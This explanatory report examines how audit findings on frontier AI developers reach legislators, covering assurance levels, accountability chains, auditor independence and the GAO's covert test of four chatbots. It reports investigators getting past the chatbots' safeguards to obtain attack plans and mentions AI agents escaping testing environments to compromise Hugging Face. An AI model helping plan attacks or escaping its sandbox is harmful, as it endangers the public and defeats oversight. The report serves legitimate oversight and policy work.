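# How independent audit findings on AI developers reach legislators, and whether they arrive in time to act

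## What an audit of an AI developer is and what legislators can do with its findings

In an audit of an AI developer, someone outside the company examines its claims, practices or systems against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. A developer is a company that trains AI models; frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable ones. Much of the evidence about how safe those models are is in internal test results, security records and meeting notes. Legislators have no routine access to this evidence, yet they have to decide whether the companies need new rules and what those rules should say. An independent audit can make some of this information available outside the company in a form that non-specialists can use.

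AI auditing is a young practice. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025. They found that outside tests varied widely in depth and that a few early pilots came close to auditing as they define it, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper describes in detail what such audits could look like, and it also advocates for them. Miles Brundage, its lead author and a former policy chief at OpenAI, founded AVERI (Fortune, 2026), a non-profit institute that campaigns for independent safety audits. Several of his co-authors work for organisations whose main work is testing AI models.

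### Audits, evaluations and other reports

A finding is a conclusion the auditor has recorded, such as that the company broke its own safety rules or that a model has a dangerous capability. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. It may be part of an audit, but on its own it doesn't show whether the company kept its promises. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department centre now called CAISI, have both tested models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, those tests revealed safety problems that the developers then fixed.

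Developers also publish their own safety reports, usually as a "system card" that describes a new model's properties and risks. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a similar report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might carry out sabotage. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, then reviewed Anthropic's methods and evidence to give an outside judgement of the company's claims. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits of a frontier developer.

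An auditor can find a weak testing environment before AI agents escape from it, whereas an incident report starts from something that has already gone wrong. *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AI agents broke out of testing environments and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An account of how those agents got out would be an incident report.

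A whistleblower discloses information from inside the company without its consent. For example, an employee might tell a government agency that a published safety statement is misleading. Such a disclosure can reveal what the company kept from its auditors, but it covers only what one person knows and is initially unverified. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, therefore treats third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and adverse event reporting as separate instruments.

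The stated standard is currently the weak part of the definition. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing regulation mostly requires developers to have some safety policy but sets few requirements for what the policy must achieve. An auditor can therefore hold a company to its own promises, but a company that promised little will pass easily. Proposed laws would go further, though some are imprecise. The July text of one bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent auditors could apply that test to the same model and reach different conclusions.

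### One model or the whole company

An auditor can examine a single model or the organisation that built it. Brundage and colleagues argue for examining the organisation, because a correct conclusion about one part of a company can mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

The simplest mistake in an audit is to examine only the best-behaved product. A developer runs many models at once, including research models, previews for partners and versions for particular customers, and the flagship may be the safest of them. Another mistake is to miss a change of settings, because the same model becomes more dangerous if the company loosens a filter or connects the model to a new tool after the audit. Safe components can also add up to an unsafe system, as when a model refuses a harmful request in conversation but helps with it once other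 software has broken the job into many small steps. Finally, an audit can overlook poor security around a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), even if the company guards its public product well. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards built around the public product, and at least two frontier developers have already lost research secrets to theft.

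An audit of the whole organisation covers computing hardware and governance as well as models. Auditors can find unannounced training runs in records of how the company uses its computers. Governance includes who decides on a release, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff feel pressure to cut corners. It also includes internal deployment, which is the developer's own use of a model. This often begins before release, and a test of the public product would miss it.

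All this costs more and takes longer, and Brundage and colleagues concede that it is hard to achieve. One advantage for legislators is that a finding about how a company makes decisions will probably still be true when a committee reads it. A company's governance and safety culture change slowly, so the paper suggests examining them once or twice a year, whereas a model's behaviour can change from one week to the next.

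### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The level measures the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical work | What the auditor could conclude | What the audit could miss |
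|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months on one system, with outside access to the model and a small amount of internal information | Three weeks of testing gave no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least, with a partial view of the model's workings, internal safety documents and interviews across the company | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
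| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine any area of concern | Computing records show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by independent teams, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

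The important step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because up to AAL-2 an auditor can catch mistakes and negligence but has to assume that the company is not actively lying. A legislator can therefore treat a clean report at that level as decent evidence that a developer is not careless, but only as poor evidence that it is not deceiving the public.

In practice, legislators can expect audits at the lower levels. Brundage and colleagues estimate that AAL-1 would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 per engagement, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. In January 2026 they thought that, given investment, AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading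 companies. Fortune likened AAL-1 to the outside testing that AI companies already allow, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call it an audit. A company executive who tells a committee that "independent auditors" have examined a model may be describing three weeks of tests, so the committee should first ask which level the audit reached.

A legislature should also ask what the auditor found before the final draft. Audits under this proposal are collaborative, and the company may fix a fault before the results are published. That is good for safety, but legislators may then learn less from the published version about how the company behaves when nobody is checking. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary. The proposal does not list legislatures as recipients.

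### Where an auditor's authority comes from

Some auditors are public bodies with their own mandate. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, and in spring 2026 it tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. It did so without the developers' knowledge, a departure from its usual reviews of government, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Investigators got past the safeguards of all four products and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. The companies could not refuse or shape the test, but the investigators were testing commercial products from the outside, so the exercise was closer to an evaluation than to an audit of the companies.

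A law can instead require developers to undergo audits by private auditors. One bill published by the New York State Senate would require large frontier developers to show a "third party verifier" unredacted versions of the safety documents they publish, and would bar them from making the verifier's pay depend on the result. OpenAI has endorsed a plan for mandatory outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Such a law has the advantage that developers cannot simply decline an audit, but much still depends on who chooses the auditor and who pays.

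Other outsiders get access by agreement with the developer, as METR did at Anthropic. They may see internal documents that GAO's investigators could not, but on terms the developer has accepted. Brundage and colleagues report that these contracts are usually confidential and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

Real arrangements do not always fit one of these descriptions. CAISSI is a government body, but it at first relied on companies volunteering details of their models (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new body under President Trump, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. This pressure comes from the executive branch and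 is not backed by a statute like New York's.

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing under public supervision, arguing that governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts. The GAO exercise suggests a limit to that argument, because a small public team with no special access produced a finding about four leading developers and reported it to the legislature that had requested the work.

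### What a legislature can do with a finding

The mildest response is to ask questions. Members of a parliament can question ministers, and members of Congress can question officials and company executives. In August 2026, the Associated Press reported, Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Legislators can also ask questions at hearings, in public and on the record. In the first week of December, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, at a series of hearings.

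If the answers are inadequate, many legislatures can compel documents and testimony. Committees of the US Congress do this by subpoena, a legal order that carries penalties for refusal. A committee may need this power to get details that the public version of an audit report leaves out. It would most naturally use the power in an investigation, such as the Senate's into OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach.

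Legislatures also control money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, and Congress could change that amount if an audit showed the centre was missing things. Legislators can also order or request further audits, as Hassan did with GAO. Passing laws is the strongest of these powers and usually the slowest.

A legislature usually cannot halt a release itself. A committee can embarrass a company or threaten it with legislation, but the authority to block a particular product normally belongs to a regulator, a minister or a court, acting under a law the legislature passed earlier. According to Hashim and colleagues, three bills before Congress in December 2026 would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous AI models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release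 of an advanced model, which they describe as in effect a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Even if one of these bills passed, an audit finding could prevent a release only if it reached the regulator, not just Congress, before the launch.

### Three meanings of "in time"

Whether a finding arrives in time depends on what someone hopes to do with it.

An audit finding arrives in time to influence the audited model's release if it reaches someone who can delay or change that release before deployment, when outside users get the model. For the reasons above, that person is rarely a legislator. Legislators can apply pressure, but only if they hear of the finding while the decision is still open. If the danger lies in internal deployment, the finding must arrive even earlier.

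A finding arrives in time to limit harm after release if the model is still in use and someone can repair its safeguards, restrict access to it or withdraw it. A legislature can then press the developer and the regulator, or warn the public. There is much less opportunity to limit harm if the developer has published the model's weights, since anyone may already have a copy.

A finding can help set rules for the next model only if it reaches legislators before they settle those rules and the rules take effect before the model arrives. This use allows the most time, but it is also more demanding, because legislators must be able to learn something from the finding about models that the auditor never saw. Drug regulation offers a precedent. The United States required approval before later medicines could be sold, but only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 had killed more than 100 people.

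Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. A report can therefore reach a committee well before a vote and still describe a system that has since changed.

The four products that GAO tested were already on the market when the tests began in spring 2026, so the finding could not influence their release. GAO dated its report 16 October and made it public on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that by then Google was saying the tests concerned earlier models. OpenAI had taken the requests that produced 325 of the responses, rerun them on its newer GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals, which GAO did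 not independently verify. The public version of the report also withholds which product gave which answers. The finding may have helped the companies limit harm, since they described safeguards added after the tests, but it gave legislators little to use against any one product.

GAO's findings could still arrive early enough to inform the next set of rules. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, has said that one of its first hearings will examine AI risks, and she has called for legislation. The developers' objections matter less for writing new rules. GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use them to rank the products. But investigators got past the safeguards of all four products in less than 12 hours of testing each, and a legislator deciding whether to require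 outside testing before release can use that result even if none of those models is still in service.

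## The accountability chain from developer to legislature

GAO's report told Congress about weaknesses in four AI products, but it did not require the companies behind them to explain themselves to Congress. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a single person, such as a minister, or a body, such as a court or a parliament.

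### Why receiving a report is not enough

Bovens divides accountability into informing, questioning and judging. An audit report helps mainly with informing, and only partly, because the auditor can establish what happened but only the company can explain why. If an auditor finds that a developer released a model before completing its safety tests, a committee still needs to learn whether the executives knew and how they justified it. The committee then has to question them on weak answers and judge whether the conduct was acceptable, which may have consequences for the company.

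Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires a possible penalty. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of a penalty separates being held to account from merely supplying information, even if nobody imposes it. He also counts informal consequences, such as having to answer questions in front of television cameras. This broad definition suits legislatures, whose means of punishing a company are mostly informal.

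Transparency alone does not meet the definition of accountability. A published report gives a forum the information it needs, but does not require any forum to examine the report or the company to discuss it.

Accountability in this sense also happens after the event, when the actor explains what it did. It can still help a legislator prevent harm because, as Bovens points out, actors anticipate how a forum will judge them and adjust their plans. A developer may take more care over its next release if it expects hard questions about the last one.

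Bovens wrote about public bodies in the European Union, which exercise delegated powers. An AI developer has no delegated powers, so its duty to explain itself has to come from a statute, a contract or its own promise. Without one of these, a legislature can be willing to act as a forum, but the developer has no duty to answer to it.

### From the developer to the voters

In a democracy, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate much of it to ministers, who rely on officials and agencies. Each party accounts for its conduct to the one above it, so those in the middle are both actors, who give accounts, and forums, who receive them. An audit can connect a private company to the bottom of this chain, either through a regulator or, less directly, through the company's own board. The table shows the usual arrangement at each link, though laws and company structures vary.

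| Link | Who appoints the recipient of the account | Who pays the recipient | Who must answer | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to auditor | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | The developer, as far as a contract or law requires | The auditor can only criticise or resign |
| Executives to board, using the audit | Usually the shareholders | The company | The executives | The board can dismiss executives |
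| Developer to regulator | A minister or president | Taxpayers | The developer | The regulator, if a law lets it fine the company or restrict a model |
| Regulator to minister or agency head | A prime minister or president | Taxpayers | The officials in charge | The minister can overrule or replace them, unless the law protects their independence |
| Minister or agency head to legislature | Voters | Taxpayers | The minister or agency head | A parliament can force a minister out; Congress can cut funds or impeach |
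| Legislature to voters | Nobody | Nobody | Each member, at elections | Voters can elect someone else |

The link between developer and auditor is the only one in the chain where the party being examined normally chooses and pays its examiner. Of the outsiders in the chain, the auditor knows the most about the company and has the least power over it.

Public audit offices have a similar weakness. According to Bovens, they can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. They rely on parliament to press the minister, who can press the agency. He calls this diagonal accountability, because the auditor has no authority over the agency but reports to someone who does. A private auditor of an AI developer needs similar backing. If its contract stops it from reporting to anyone with power over the company, the executives can ignore its advice with few consequences.

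*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of people who audit algorithms, suggests that companies often ignore auditors' recommendations. Of its 152 respondents, 56 had taken part in an audit. Eighty per cent of the auditors had recommended changes that the company never made. They ranked companies' reluctance to be audited and the cost of an audit as their two biggest barriers. Once an audit was under way, though, their most common unmet needs concerned what the company did with the findings, which better testing methods would not solve. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and 23 lacked the power to require changes before deployment. The survey is small and old, and it covers auditors of systems such as hiring software rather than frontier models.

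A legislature can skip several links in the chain by calling the developer directly. It then faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who was responsible. Committees usually respond by summoning the chief executive, who has the authority to answer but may not know what happened. An audit of the whole organisation can help if it records who approved a release and what evidence they had seen, because the committee then knows whom else to call.

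### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators can look for problems themselves or wait for others to report them. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a paper on how Congress supervises federal agencies, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) called these two approaches police patrols and fire alarms. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Congress patrols by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings itself, which is expensive. With fire alarms, it sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch the agencies on its behalf. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a Congress that seldom patrols has not necessarily abandoned its duty, since alarms may be more efficient.

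Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) uses the term more loosely, for oversight that begins when something has gone badly wrong in the executive branch and usually made the news. The difference matters for AI because an alarm in the original sense can go off before anyone is hurt, whereas by the time a scandal makes the news, the harm has often already happened.

An audit report combines features of a patrol and an alarm. It is like a patrol because the auditor inspects the company whether or not anyone has complained, though the auditor works outside the legislature. For legislators, a serious finding works like an alarm because it tells them about something they were not monitoring. GAO's test of the four chatbots was closer to a true patrol, since a senator had asked for it.

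Ordinary complaints are a poor way for legislators to learn about problems with frontier AI. A business knows when an agency has refused it a licence and can complain to its representative, but people outside an AI developer are unlikely to know when a model in internal use has failed a safety test. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on complaint systems and finds that they work best when the people reporting have good information. Complaints about American nursing homes predicted how the homes would perform at later inspections. But residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to complain about the condition of their streets, so streets that drew no complaints could still be in poor condition. Almost the whole public is badly placed to complain about frontier AI, so legislators depend on auditors and whistleblowers to report problems.

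Patrols take up committee staff time every month, and the staff need enough technical knowledge to read reports from several developers and notice what is missing, such as a test that one company ran and another left out. Alarms take little time until one goes off, when the committee has to judge quickly whether the finding is serious, probably while the company disputes it. A committee with one or two technical advisers could not patrol every frontier developer, but it could follow up a few findings a year if each came with a plain statement of which rule the company broke and how sure the auditor was.

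Politics also affects which alarms committees answer. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that congressional committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, so patrols still happen. They add that committees often answer alarms to look good to interest groups and constituents. A chatbot that has harmed children will probably get a hearing sooner than weak security around a model's weights, even if the security problem is more dangerous. Members also have an incentive to leave the duller work to their colleagues.

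### The same finding in four hands

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer released a model even though the developer's own tests had put the model above a danger limit in the company's safety policy. What happens next depends on who learns of the finding and what they are free to do.

If an auditor reports only to the developer, the company may repair the fault within days, faster than any committee could act. Bovens judges accountability partly by whether it helps an organisation learn and partly by whether it gives elected bodies control. A private report can help the developer learn, but it gives elected bodies no control because no outside forum receives the findings. Even the company's board may not see them if the executives who commissioned the audit withhold the result.

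**A regulator receives the finding and does nothing.** The developer has informed a forum that may have the power to fine it, but the link between developer and regulator fails at the stages of judgement and consequences. The regulator may have a good reason, such as doubts about the auditor's method. It should be able to explain that reason to a minister and to the legislature, but they cannot ask about a decision they have never heard of, so one regulator's silence can stop every link above it from working.

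**A committee hears the finding in secret and cannot speak of it.** Its members can question the company, cut a budget or draft a bill, but they cannot tell other members why the bill is urgent or tell voters what they did about the danger. The company also escapes bad publicity, which is often the worst a legislature can do to it directly. The accountability chain breaks between the committee and the rest of its chamber, and between the legislature and the voters. If the finding would teach someone to carry out an attack, that is a good reason to withhold the method, but it does not justify hiding from the public that the company broke its own rule.

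Publishing an audit finding informs people but does not make the developer accountable, because the developer has no duty to explain itself and no forum has a duty to ask for an explanation. Publication can still have an effect by creating public pressure. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 89% of respondents agreed that companies do not act on ethical problems with AI unless they face such pressure. The survey recorded the opinions of auditors, researchers and campaigners and did not measure what companies do.

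Publication without a duty to respond is the easiest of these failures for a legislature to repair, because any member can read the report and ask for a hearing, and a committee with subpoena power can insist on one. If the finding stays with the developer or with a regulator that does not disclose it, legislators do not know there is anything to ask about. A private report may still be better for safety in the short run if the company is conscientious, but the legislature cannot know whether it is.

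### Who checks the auditor

All four cases assume that the finding is correct. Legislators have long had trouble deciding whether to believe people who know more than they do. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes scholars who assume that officials use their expertise to mislead legislators, and who conclude that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. A committee that relies on an auditor to check a developer has the same problem with the auditor, who may be incompetent or too close to the developer.

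It is hard to check an auditor's competence without agreed methods. Only 7% of the auditors surveyed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* used a standardised framework and set of tools. Of the 43 asked for a link to their work, only seven provided any documentation and four provided results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements. Even experienced, well-meaning auditors need common rules. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made such inspections more accurate and consistent.

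An auditor's independence depends heavily on who chooses and pays them. Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes, from organic food labels to clinical trials. In nine of them, the organisation under audit chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their accountants. AI developers follow the same practice, which has a poor record. Car owners who can pick their own inspector tend to pick a lenient one, and an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before. An auditor of frontier AI may feel this pressure more strongly than a car inspector, because there are only a few frontier developers and losing one client could mean losing a large part of the market.

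Some of the best evidence comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They studied industrial plants that had to undergo pollution audits. Some plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, while independent inspectors rechecked a sample of their readings. In the second year, these auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The auditors chosen by the plants systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less.

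The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not prove that payment alone made the difference. The rechecks may have mattered just as much, and they are harder to copy in AI. A second inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again, but rechecking a conclusion that a company's safety team is afraid to delay a release would probably require repeating many of the interviews.

Hiring software provides an example closer to AI. HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, commissioned an audit from an outside firm, ORCAA. According to Raji and colleagues, the audit examined documents about just one of the company's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. HireVue controlled the scope and the publicity, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Raji and colleagues conclude that an outside audit on such terms may be hard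 to distinguish from a company's audit of itself. A legislator can reasonably give the two about the same weight.

They recommend that a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the audits. They also propose an oversight board modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron. American companies still choose and pay their accountants, but this board inspects the accountants' work. One study found that auditors whom the board could inspect did better audits than auditors it could not inspect. However, the board keeps some of the faults it finds in an accounting firm confidential if the firm corrects them within 12 months, so a committee could spend most of a year trusting an auditor whose methods the board already knew to be poor.

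Accreditation is more contested. Raji and colleagues found that auditors need some form of official recognition in every scheme they examined where a company picks its own third-party auditor. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini recommend a formal system for evaluating AI auditors, possibly with accreditation, but their respondents ranked accreditation among the three least important of 13 possible reforms. This may be because auditors are reluctant to be supervised, or because accreditation makes little sense before the field has agreed on what a good audit is.

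If the government chooses the auditor instead of the company, the choice is exposed to political pressure. A government that sees leadership in AI as a matter of national security may prefer auditors who do not slow its companies down, and one in a dispute with a developer may want an auditor who will obstruct that developer. A minister who has already approved a model has a personal interest in a clean report. The Gujarat experiment does not settle this objection, because it did not test what happens when the government wants a particular answer. Public bodies can also miss things without political interference. Raji and colleagues point out that the US government's regular tests of facial recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups for years, until outside researchers drew attention to them.

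This objection is a good reason not to let a minister pick the auditor for a particular company, but it does not justify leaving the choice with the developer. Random assignment from a list of qualified auditors, as in Gujarat, takes the choice away from both. An independent board with fixed terms would be safer than a minister for deciding who is on that list. The larger practical difficulty is that few people can audit a frontier developer. A short list limits the benefit of a random draw, and frequent changes of auditor waste the months auditors spend learning how a company works. Until there are more qualified auditors, checking their work may achieve more than rotating them.

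### The internal auditor

Internal auditors, by contrast, are part of the company they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as a standard feature of listed companies, banks and public institutions. Internal auditors are independent of the managers whose work they review because the board approves the chief audit executive's plan and receives the results directly. A company can employ its own team, hire an outside firm, or have an internal head of audit who brings in specialists.

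The main advantage of internal audit is access, because an internal auditor can in principle see everything, including unreleased models. None of the internal auditors in *Who Audits the Auditors?* reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, whereas 58% of auditors working as contractors and 50% of fully independent ones did. Internal audit can also continue throughout the year and exposes fewer secrets to outsiders. It would fill a gap, because Gomez and colleagues found little evidence in late 2025 that anyone was checking developers' governance and company-wide controls in this way.

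The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, requires companies to make someone responsible for assessing whether their management of severe risks is adequate, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent. The Code does not specify whether that person should be an employee or an outsider.

This chain stops at the board, which is a problem for a legislature. Directors owe their duties mainly to the company, and they may decide that a known risk is worth taking. A reporting line to the board may also offer little protection if the founder dominates the directors. Raji and colleagues recall that Google dismissed researchers on its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. Those researchers were not internal auditors with a route to the board, but their treatment illustrates the risk of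 relying on employees to criticise a product that the company considers vital. Raji and colleagues accept that internal audits are valuable and object only to relying on them alone.

Internal audit reports could still help legislators after something has gone wrong, because they are dated and go to named directors. A committee that obtained them by subpoena could establish what the board knew before a release and ask the directors why they let it go ahead.

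## Public bodies that test AI systems and whom they report to

Developers neither choose nor pay the public bodies that test their products, which removes one of the main weaknesses of private audits. GAO and the UK's National Audit Office work for legislatures. CAISI and UK AISI are parts of government departments, so officials and ministers see their findings first and largely decide who else sees them.

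These bodies also differ in their access to developers. GAO can report findings directly to Congress but has no general right to inspect AI developers. CAISI and UK AISI can test unreleased models because developers have agreed to it, but neither has a standing legal duty to report the results to legislators.

| Body | Works for | Access to AI developers | Who normally gets its findings first | Standing duty to report to the legislature |
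|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Congress | Public products; company records only if a law or agreement allows it | The members who asked for the work | Yes |
| National Audit Office | Parliament | Almost none, because it audits government | Parliament, after the department has checked the facts | Yes |
| CAISSI | US Commerce Department | Unreleased models, by voluntary agreement | The developer and officials | None |
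| UK AISI | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Unreleased models, by voluntary agreement | The developer and officials | None |

### How GAO handles a request

The president cannot dismiss the head of GAO, the Comptroller General, who serves a single 15-year term. Congress can order a GAO study by law. It did so in 2020, when it required regular reports on the pandemic response, and some members now propose a study of the market in AI auditors. Committee chairs and ranking members (the most senior members from the minority party) can also request a study by letter. GAO puts studies required by law first and requests from committee leaders second. Requests from other members come last, and GAO may never start work on them.

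Once GAO accepts a request, its staff agree with the requester what the audit will cover and roughly how long it will take. The requester has no say over the findings. After gathering evidence, the audit team sends a draft to the bodies it examined, which usually have up to 30 days to comment. GAO prints their comments in the final report with its own response. If GAO makes a recommendation to a federal agency, the head of that agency has 180 days to tell Congress in writing what the agency has done about it or plans to do. GAO keeps a public list of recommendations and checks on them for years.

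The 180-day rule requires an agency to explain itself to Congress, which can cut its budget. For example, in an undercover audit of government websites, GAO staff wrote to 23 agencies as members of the public to report pages that disabled people could not use. By May 2026, nine of the agencies had not fixed the problem, according to FedScoop's *Agencies left website accessibility problems unfixed after GAO flagged them* (2026). GAO made recommendations to the Departments of Agriculture and Housing and Urban Development, which must now reply to Congress.

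GAO has a statutory right to see the records of federal agencies, but its rights over private companies are much narrower. It can subpoena a company's records only if another law, or an agreement with the company, entitles GAO to see them. In practice, this mostly applies to certain federal contractors. A developer that sells its models to the government might have to show GAO some of its contract records, but GAO usually could not see its safety tests, computing logs or board minutes.

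Even with a right to agency records, an auditor may not get them. GAO spent 18 months examining how teams from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, had used government data. Two agencies never answered its requests, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*. A third, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), argued that GAO had no authority to conduct an audit for a ranking member. GAO rejected the argument but still could not determine how much access the teams had been given.

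Senator Maggie Hassan was also a ranking member when she asked GAO to look into AI. GAO tested products that anyone could use and needed nothing from the companies, so the developers could not have used NOAA's argument to obstruct her.

### The covert test of four chatbots

As the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, Hassan asked GAO how someone could use commercial AI tools to threaten national security and damage the economy. GAO worked on the audit from December 2025 to October 2026 and ran the tests in the spring, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026).

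GAO has long experience of covert testing, though mainly of government. *Investigative Operations* (2007), testimony to a House committee, describes a team that GAO created in 2005 to look for weaknesses in federal agencies. Its investigators once used counterfeit documents to carry radioactive material across the northern and southern US borders. After a test, GAO said, the team would tell officials they had been tested, share the results and suggest any necessary remedies.

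GAO had previously relied more on AI developers' own word. An earlier GAO report on generative AI listed safeguards that commercial developers "state" they use, such as monitoring for misuse and simulated attacks by experts. The covert test checked whether such safeguards worked.

Investigators used surveys and web traffic data to pick four of the most popular American platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They tested each platform once, randomly assigning two to a scenario about a bomb intended to kill many people and the other two to a scenario about economic damage from an attack on the electrical grid.

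According to GAO's report on the tests, *Artificial Intelligence*, each platform resisted somewhat, by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got usable information from all four in less than 12 hours each. They then checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology, told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had confirmed one device would detonate (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*). GAO judged the plans largely viable, although one proposed date did not match any scheduled event and some of the maps were wrong.

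Little of this information was secret. GAO was mainly concerned about speed. It said the platforms had done in hours what could have taken weeks or months, and that they could suggest ideas that basic research would not readily turn up. Anthropic objected that GAO had not compared the results with what people could achieve without AI. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but replied that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work, International Business Times UK reports. The claim about weeks or months is therefore GAO's judgement rather than a measurement, and legislators should be careful about basing a law on it.

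OpenAI raised a different problem, that the report did not consistently separate what came from the platforms' answers, from outside sources and from the investigators' own experience. Investigators had used all three to assemble the plans. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately supplied usable information, according to MeriTalk. OpenAI's complaint matters particularly for judging how much a beginner would gain from the platforms, because professional investigators probably know better what to ask for and which answers to discard. GAO acknowledged that the time needed would vary with the user's experience.

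GAO also stated that it had tested only the versions available at the time and that, for safety reasons, it had not tried out every instruction. It assessed whether the information could help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed. Four trials were too few for statistical analysis, but a single failure shows that a product's safeguards can fail.

### How the companies replied

All four companies sent written comments saying their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI, which gave the most specific account, reviewed the ChatGPT responses, identified three that fell short of its policies, and said its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had refused the prompts that produced them. This admission is useful because OpenAI had an incentive to report few failures.

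Outside the report, OpenAI put more emphasis on the product's age. A spokesperson told ABC News that the tests had taken place months earlier on an older version of ChatGPT and that OpenAI had since made considerable safety improvements, as Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports. The point is fair, but a developer could make it about almost any audit. GAO's took about ten months, and developers now change their models more often than that. A committee that set findings aside because a newer model existed would rarely have any it could use. It would do better to ask the company to let someone else repeat the test on the newer model.

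SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it varies its moderation by risk and that GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company considers less risky than free or foreign ones. If paying customers in the United States face weaker safeguards, legislators have good reason to ask about it, since an attacker can also buy a subscription. Google described its pre-launch checks and pointed to its policy against dangerous uses, which it expects users to obey. The checks may help, but the policy is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack.

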